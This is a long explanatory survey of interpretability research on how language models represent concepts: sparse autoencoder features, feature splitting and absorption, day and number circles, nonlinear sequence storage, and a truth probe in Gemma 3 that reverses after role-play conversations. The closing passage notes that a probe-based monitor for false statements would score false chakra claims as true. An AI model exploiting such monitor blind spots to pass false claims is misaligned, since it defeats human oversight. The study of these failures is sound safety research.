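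A feature in layer 29 also had the label "references to coffee", which another language model had written from examples. It fired on "coff" in general, including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and used words like "casket" instead. A feature labelled "Morocco" fired on other words containing "mor", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on a photographer's exposure settings.

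These are selected examples, so they don't show how many labels are wrong. They are also stronger evidence against the labels than against the directions. The funeral experiment suggests that the layer-29 feature affects whether the model writes "coff", whatever the word means. A person who relied on the label would misunderstand the feature, but it might still function as a single unit in the model. The "exposure" feature is harder to classify, since it could represent a word, a mixture of several concepts, or a broad concept that the label describes badly.

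Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers of the network. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary can split one feature into several. If a network has a fixed set of units, a larger dictionary should instead find more of them without changing those already found. In their experiments, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, which mainly covered letters, digits, and strings that decode to ordinary text. Another dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. In Claude, a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the next one and eleven in the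 largest.

This is called feature splitting, and it raises the old question of whether "dog" is one concept or a collection of breeds. Some of the finer distinctions help the model predict the next token. In base64, for example, a single-digit token is never followed by another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined them, so a model can predict better if it separates digits from letters. But a single correct list of concepts could include both "San Francisco" and the eleven features it splits into only if the list contained both broad concepts and their parts.

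Dictionary size also determines which concepts get a feature. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Across several categories, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. So the absence of a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, and the number of features mostly reflects the size of the dictionary.

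Absorption is a more serious problem, because it makes a feature fail on clear examples of its own concept. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" fires there instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), so the word "short" gives the activation (1, 1). With one entry for each direction, the strengths add up to 2. With a single entry along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), a strength of 1.41 gives the same activation. The autoencoder therefore lowers its penalty by using the diagonal entry for "short" and the general one for other words that start with S. The general feature then represents "starts with S, except in 'short'", which is a less natural unit than "starts with S".

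Researchers detect absorption by training a linear probe for the general concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the feature doesn't. Absorption also helps explain why plain probes can be better detectors. A probe trained on labels can respond to (1, 0) wherever it occurs, while the autoencoder has spread the concept over several entries. AxBench ranked sparse autoencoders below simple baselines, and Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when researchers already know which concept they want. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the same advice in the title of an earlier paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which they cite in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). But a probe can succeed by reading a mixture of several units, so its better performance doesn't show that the dictionary's directions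 aren't units.

### Different seeds and a scrambled network

Barez and colleagues report that even autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary.

This may happen because several dictionaries fit equally well. That is likely when the true directions lie close together, because different sparse sums can then give the same activation. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2026 study by Miller and colleagues addressed this by training a language model together with its autoencoder and keeping the directions at right angles, which gave each activation a unique description. But this method changes the network to suit the dictionary, so it can't show which units the original network used.

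Dictionaries made for different networks can contain similar features. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from a different random start and made a dictionary for it. For each feature in the first dictionary, they looked for the most similar feature in the second, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So the dictionaries recovered something that both networks shared, but this could have been a property of the text rather than of the networks, since both had the same training data.

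To separate the two, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. The autoencoder still produced many features that looked interpretable, each of which fired on a single token such as "file" or "nature". Such features are expected because even a scrambled network computes similar activations each time it receives the same token. The other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them.

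An interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that the network learned a concept, especially if the feature responds to only one word. A feature that recognises addition through a chain of function calls is much harder to explain without learning. However, Bricken and colleagues used blind ratings only for the trained network's features, and judged the scrambled network's by inspection. Blind ratings of the scrambled network's features would have shown how much of the trained network's median score of 12 came from training.

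### Newer autoencoders

In 2024, several groups changed how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. "Top-k" versions drop the penalty, which caused strengths to be understated, and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each input. Others learn a separate threshold for each entry. That year, researchers also published collections of trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and one group scaled the method to GPT-4. A collection for Gemma 3 followed in 2025.

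Sparse autoencoders with learned thresholds have reconstructed activations most accurately at a given sparsity. But in SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, better reconstruction didn't reliably improve performance on other tasks. Barez and colleagues, who report this result in their 2026 survey, advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one valid approximate description of the activations rather than the true list of features.

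In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that the linear sum is part of the problem. Replacing the activations of OpenLLaMA-3B with an autoencoder's reconstructions changed the model's output about three times as much as random errors did. Claflin then added a component that predicted the missing part of each activation from the active features and products of pairs of features. This reduced the reconstruction error by 23%.

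Claflin takes the result as evidence that networks also encode how concepts combine, so that "surprise" with "birthday" differs from "surprise" with "diagnosis" in a way that adding the two concepts cannot capture. But 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part of the new component and 4.5% from the products. So the component mostly recovered linear information that the autoencoder had missed, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might have found some of it.

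### The atomic theory

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that there is an idealised set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find and smaller dictionaries would summarise. Peng and colleagues turned this into a mathematical theory in 2026. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions, each multiplied by a positive strength, drawn from a fixed list of $M$ "atoms". They also assume that the atoms are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable.

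In their first theorem, they prove that this list is unique among efficient ones. Suppose that the inputs include every combination of $K$ atoms, at sufficiently varied strengths. Then no dictionary can reproduce all the activations while using fewer than $K$ entries at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. Any dictionary that reproduces the activations with $M$ entries, using at most $K$ at a time, contains the same atoms, possibly in a different order.

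Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree on its own, which now takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Geometrically, if at most two atoms are active at a time, the activations for trees and sidewalks lie in one plane, and those for trees and dogs lie in another. The two planes meet along the direction for "tree", so an efficient dictionary has to include that direction.

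The theorem resolves part of the earlier worry about minimality. In the layer that stored colour and shape, odd mixtures of the two were as minimal as colour and shape. That layer had only four different activations, all in one plane, so there were none in other planes to rule out the mixtures. With richer data, minimality can narrow the choice to one list.

Real text is never as rich as the theorem requires, since most combinations of concepts don't occur. The theorem also assumes that the atoms exist. Peng and colleagues concede that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

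They therefore derived predictions that an experiment could refute. They proved in their second theorem that a dictionary too small for all the atoms will recover the most frequent ones, provided that training allows a suitable number of active entries. Larger dictionaries should then keep these atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, or 64 atoms for 4,096 entries, ignoring constant factors.

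The experiments found far more agreement than that. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for the first model and 69.4% for the second had a match in every larger dictionary. Between pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.

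A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two directions would almost never be this close by chance in thousands of dimensions, but directions 46 degrees apart could still represent related concepts rather than the same one. Peng and colleagues then compared when the features were active, requiring a correlation of 0.7. By this measure, the shares of matching features were somewhat lower for dictionaries of different sizes, at 59.7% and 66.4%. The roughly 3,000 stable directions are also only a small part of a dictionary with 131,072 entries, and there is no larger dictionary to check its rarest features against.

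The theory's most surprising prediction is that broad features lost through splitting should return. The table shows how often the "begins with a" feature in the Gemini dictionaries fired on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

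With 512 dictionary entries, one feature covers the whole family. With 2,048, there are features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contains some of the direction for "a", so the general feature often doesn't activate. With 131,072, the general and specific features are separate. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest ones. Much of the splitting may therefore come from too strict a limit on active entries.

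They suspect that the same thing happened in Claude. The features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco point in directions similar to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, perhaps because all of these features, including the Golden Gate Bridge one, combine a shared San Francisco atom with something specific to each place.

The theory also determines directions less definitely when one concept always implies another. Suppose "pet" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" has (0, 1), and every text about dogs activates both, giving (1, 1). The same activation is 2 × (1, 0) + (−1, 1), so (−1, 1) could equally be the direction for "dog". Both descriptions use two entries and activate them on the same texts. Peng and colleagues accept that in such cases only the pattern of activity is determined. Many everyday concepts belong to hierarchies like this, so an autoencoder might identify "dog"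 as a unit without finding its true direction.

All of these tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search, so the results don't show that the features of a language model like Claude are equally stable. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models as a natural next step. The results also don't show that a network uses the directions, because the experiments compared dictionaries and didn't intervene on a model.

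### Reconstruction and usefulness

Even a perfectly stable dictionary might not contain units of knowledge in the sense used by Schut and colleagues, who require information that is minimal and helps to solve a task. Sparsity is a reasonable stand-in for minimality, at least when the data are rich enough to decide between equally sparse solutions. Features that reappear across texts also fit Barez and colleagues' preferred definition of a concept, which emphasises reuse. Usefulness is less certain, because the dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations, which the model itself never has to do.

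The two tasks can have different best solutions. Squared error weights all directions equally, but later layers may depend heavily on one direction and ignore another. Claflin's comparison with random errors suggests that an autoencoder can therefore leave out a small part of the activation that has a large effect on the output. Reconstruction also favours frequent concepts over important ones. For example, an autoencoder trained on AlphaZero's activations from ordinary positions would probably use most of its entries for common arrangements of pieces and might miss a rare idea that wins games.

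Usefulness therefore needs separate evidence. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the effect is specific to that concept. The code features in Claude have passed some such tests, but researchers have individually examined only a tiny share of the 12 million live features. The "coff" feature might do well on all three tests if the concept is the string of letters and not the drink. It would then be a small unit that helps the model predict the next token, even though no person would have listed it as a concept.

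## Concepts that are not a fixed direction

If a network lays a concept out along a curve, a sparse autoencoder will need many dictionary entries, each covering a small part of the curve. Researchers have found several such curves in language models and, for some, have tested whether the model uses them in its computation. A fixed direction can also fail because what it appears to represent may change during a conversation.

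### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1, with 51.4 degrees between neighbouring days. Monday lies at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Friday, Saturday and Sunday lie below the horizontal axis.

A linear probe for Monday can use the direction (1, 0). Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday each score 0.62, and the other four days score below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday perfectly. By symmetry, each of the other six days has an equally good probe. A researcher who trained all seven probes would find 100% accuracy and no sign that the days are arranged in a circle.

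Yet no single direction puts the days in order, because the score along any direction rises for three or four steps around the week and falls for the others. To move every day to the next one, the network would have to rotate the plane by 51.4 degrees, since adding the same vector to each day doesn't work. For example, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is back towards Wednesday.

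Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for multi-dimensional features by grouping similar directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries. They found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, but the two coordinates of a point on a unit circle are not, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Real activations meet these conditions only to some degree, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions by how irreducible each was, and the three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

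The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the activation at the day or month to the point on the circle for a different day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt containing that different day or month. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the results suggested that the model determines the day from the point's angle on the circle.

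So these two models use a plane to determine the day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions, so a circle can be present in a model that can't do the arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate curve for whole numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

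$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^\top$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ places the nine resulting numbers in the latent space. The first term is a straight line, and each period adds a circle. With one circle, the curve is an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. The numbers 37 and 47 occupy the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, because they have the same last digit. They differ on the line and are 36 degrees apart on the last circle.

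To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran prompts containing a wrong number and replaced that number's activation with the helix fit for the right number. They measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the right number's full activation, its projection onto the nine main directions of variation, or a polynomial fit with as many terms as the helix.

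| Task | Complete activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| Divide by 5, dropping the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect, and removing its dimensions hurts addition about as much as removing the whole activation. For the other three tasks in the table, the nine main directions recover more of the effect than the helix does, so the activations probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

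Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the circles, like the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices, so there is stronger evidence that the models represent numbers as helices than that they add by rotation.

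### Using a circle without turning it

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. If a model can add numbers by rotating around circles, one would expect it to go halfway round the circle of months instead.

The model combines the month and the number of months at layer 18, at the last token of the question. A probe finds the circle of months at the word "August", but a circle for the answer does not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues located small subspaces that carry the result and copied their contents between prompts. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about six months after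 August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such copies into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the model computes with circles that fit the decimal system rather than with the circle of months.

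This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, although the two studies used different models. Moving a month's representation along the circle changes which month later layers receive, so it changes the answer even if those layers convert the month to a number before adding. Intervening on the input to the calculation can therefore show that the model identifies the month from its position on the circle without showing that it calculates by moving along the circle.

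### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A circle through the seven points for the days of the week also contains all the points in between. Researchers call such a continuous curve or surface a manifold. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), Modell and colleagues formalised the idea in 2025 by relating the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept. If the whole curve belongs to the representation, the points between two days should also have a meaning.

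*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this by moving activations in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B from one value of a concept to another, along either a straight line or a smooth curve through the average activations. In the toy circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from all seven days. The curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

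Along the curve, the model's probability moved smoothly from each day to the next, but along the line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more probable than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answers strayed from those the model gives without intervention. For days, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. For people's ages, it was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the line. The result for ages is more surprising, because ages run from low to high and one might expect a single direction to be enough.

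Gupta and colleagues then repeated the day experiment at layer 2, before nearly all of the model's computation. The output no longer changed smoothly: it barely changed when the activation was near a day and changed quickly in between, as if the model were moving the activation to the closest day. They argue that steering in layer 28 looks smooth because a change so close to the output passes almost directly into the answer.

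Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that the points between days might represent. One candidate was time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

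Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. As prompts became less certain whether an event was on Monday or Tuesday, the activation moved towards the centre along the line from one of these days. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than at full certainty. This looks much more like seven separate directions in one plane, with the activation's length along each reflecting confidence, than like one continuous circular quantity. Seven separate directions don't explain why the days appear in calendar order, but Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that correlations in the training data can produce such arrangements.

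Days are a favourable case for finding separate states, because only seven day names appear in text. Colours or ages might behave differently. The link between low sensitivity and real states is also uncertain, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

### Storing the order of a sequence

In the circle, each day still has a direction that a probe can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case without such directions. They trained networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and must store the whole sequence in a single state vector before repeating it.

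The smallest networks stored each position at a different scale. A toy version with two symbols, + and −, can store a sequence of three symbols in one number. The first symbol adds or subtracts 4, the second 2 and the third 1, so "+ − +" becomes 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. All eight sequences get different numbers. The total is positive when the first symbol is + and negative when it is −. But the second symbol is + for 7, 5, −1 and −3, and − for 3, 1, −5 and −7, and no single threshold separates these groups. The network has to remove the first symbol's contribution before it can read the second.

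Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by changing symbols in the stored state and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly.

| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
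| A different scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the third explanation works. The change alters the network's output, so the network evidently uses the scales. The larger networks pass both linear tests, so the smallest ones may use the onion because they lack space. The onion is a clear exception to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but it comes from tiny networks trained on one artificial task.

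The toy version also shows that a single network can be linear in some senses but not others. Changing the second symbol from − to + always adds 4 to the state, and the state is a sum of contributions, so writing and combining are linear, but reading is not.

Language models also have to store who did what to whom, which a plain sum of word vectors loses. To combine words with their roles, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses tensor products, which multiply every entry of a word's vector by every entry of its role's vector. With (1, 0) for both "dog" and the subject, and (0, 1) for both "man" and the object, two sentences with the same words become

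$$\text{dog bites man: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{man bites dog: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the rows stand for the words and the columns for the roles. Multiplying the first matrix by the subject vector returns (1, 0), or "dog", and multiplying the second returns "man".

The matrix is still a sum, with one term for each pair of word and role, so a linear probe can recover which word is the subject. But no single vector adds "dog" to the sentence, because the vector to add depends on whether the dog bites or is bitten. The hypothesis still holds if "dog as subject" counts as the concept, with a direction that the network builds from the word and the role.

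When the paper replaced the stored state of small recurrent networks with a reconstruction from tensor products, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. This is good evidence that the reconstruction contains what these networks use. In three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, reconstructions accounted for over 60% of the variance for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". These sentences all had the same structure, so the result doesn't show how a model represents a clause inside another clause, where each role can contain further roles.

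### Replies that rescue linearity

The circles can still be called linear, because Olah's 2024 definition allows a feature to occupy a plane. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they say that their features are linear in the sense that they lie within a low-dimensional flat subspace, and that only the claim that features are one-dimensional is false.

This reply needs to limit the number of dimensions. Any seven points fit in a flat six-dimensional space, so finding that the days lie in some flat subspace would tell us nothing. Finding that they lie in a plane is informative, because most sets of seven points don't. The reply also needs a further condition, because the toy layer that could identify French only by multiplying two coordinates had two dimensions and would pass too. The reply is harder to apply to the onion, since its positions share the same dimensions and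 none of them has a subspace of its own.

Another reply is to choose different concepts, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. For the circle, one can replace "day of the week" with seven yes-or-no concepts, or with "how close the day is to Monday", which the direction (1, 0) represents by construction.

A third option is to replace straight lines with arcs on a sphere. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, studied sentence embeddings, which lie on a sphere, and described changes such as negating a sentence as rotations along the sphere's surface. For negation, the predicted and actual embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Freenor and Alvarez present this as support for the linear representation hypothesis.

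Each of these moves can be reasonable. But researchers have to fix the number of dimensions, the kind of line and the list of concepts before they look at the activations, or nothing could refute the hypothesis. A good choice should also predict something new. For example, a regular circle fitted to six of the days predicts where the seventh should lie, which a list of seven unrelated directions cannot do. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test with numbers they had left out when fitting the helix, and these also lay along it.

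### The cost of allowing any map

Allowing researchers to read concepts from activations with any function would accommodate these exceptions, but matching an algorithm to a network would then reveal nothing about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match almost any algorithm to a network. Csordás and colleagues point out that existing methods for testing a network's algorithm already permit such maps in principle.

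For example, suppose an activation contains only "August" and "six", and the model hasn't added them yet. A flexible map can add 8 and 6 itself and output 14. Another map can output "February" from the same activation. Both would be perfectly accurate, even though the first would be evidence that the model adds in base 10 and the second would be evidence that it rotates around a circle of months.

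An intervention can succeed even if the sum exists only in the researchers' map and not in the model. To change the sum from 14 to 15, the map can replace the activation with the one for "six months after September", and the model then answers "March", as the base-10 account predicts. Feucht and colleagues avoided this by using only flat subspaces of at most 16 dimensions, which limits the map's ability to do the addition itself. They also copied the contents of these subspaces between tasks. Copying from a question about August made an ordinary sum come out as 14, which would be hard to explain if the number had existed only in the map.

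Linear methods are useful even where the hypothesis is false, because they limit how much of a result can come from the researcher's own tools. But they miss some representations, such as the onion. A reasonable compromise is to allow particular curved shapes with few adjustable parameters and to check that they can fail, since an unrestricted map rarely does. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in a random order, for example, that helix had no causal effect on the answers. The onion test was also restricted, allowing only a scaling rule based on position.

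### A truth direction that reverses

A concept can also have a direction that works well in one context and fails in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma 3, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They then trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using the model's activations at the "yes" or "no".

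Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question incorrectly. After a few exchanges, the probe began scoring false answers higher than true ones. The probe had perhaps learned which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that it had to find a direction separating true from false in both.

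They then inserted long conversations before the questions. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. True and false answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they had been along the retrained probe's direction, but for questions about the conversation's topic, true and false answers swapped positions. The model's own accuracy on chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

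The reversal doesn't depend on the model having written the conversation. Both of these conversations came from elsewhere, and one that Gemma wrote itself had a similar effect. When two chatbots in a script argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores changed much less during science fiction stories on related themes. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed the reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

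The general facts are evidence that the model did not switch to representing truth along another direction, because they stayed separated along the old one in the same conversation. The direction would have had to change for claims about chakras but not for claims about sound in a vacuum, which would be odd if truth is a single concept.

The other reading is that the probe may have found something like "what the speaker I am playing believes" rather than what is true. The two coincide as long as the model plays an ordinary assistant. This reading explains why only some answers changed places, since a believer in chakras still thinks that sound needs air. It fits the argument between two chatbots particularly well. Training on opposite day wouldn't have ruled it out, because people playing that game say false things without believing them. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over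 a change in the model's knowledge as the explanation.

The second reading needs fewer special assumptions, but the model would still represent two sets of views, one for the role and one for the facts. The old probe can't show whether the factual set exists. Researchers could check by training a new probe on such conversations across many topics. If another direction still separated true from false claims about chakras, the model would have kept the information, and the old probe would have measured something else.

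The result of a steering experiment is harder to explain by a wrong label alone. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that makes the model say "yes" more often when there is no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same vector made the model say "no" more often, so later layers must respond to the vector differently after that conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it still made the model say "yes" more often. The steering vector is not the direction that the truth probe found, and it was added at a different token, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction.

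Context can also change activations less drastically. When Gupta and colleagues put different text before the name of a day, the activations for all seven days shifted together and kept their arrangement. A probe with a fixed threshold could fail after such a shift, but the vector from Monday to Tuesday would stay nearly the same. In the chakra conversation, the true and false answers switched sides of the probe's threshold, which no new threshold can correct. A monitor using the probe to catch false statements would have scored the false claims about chakras as true.
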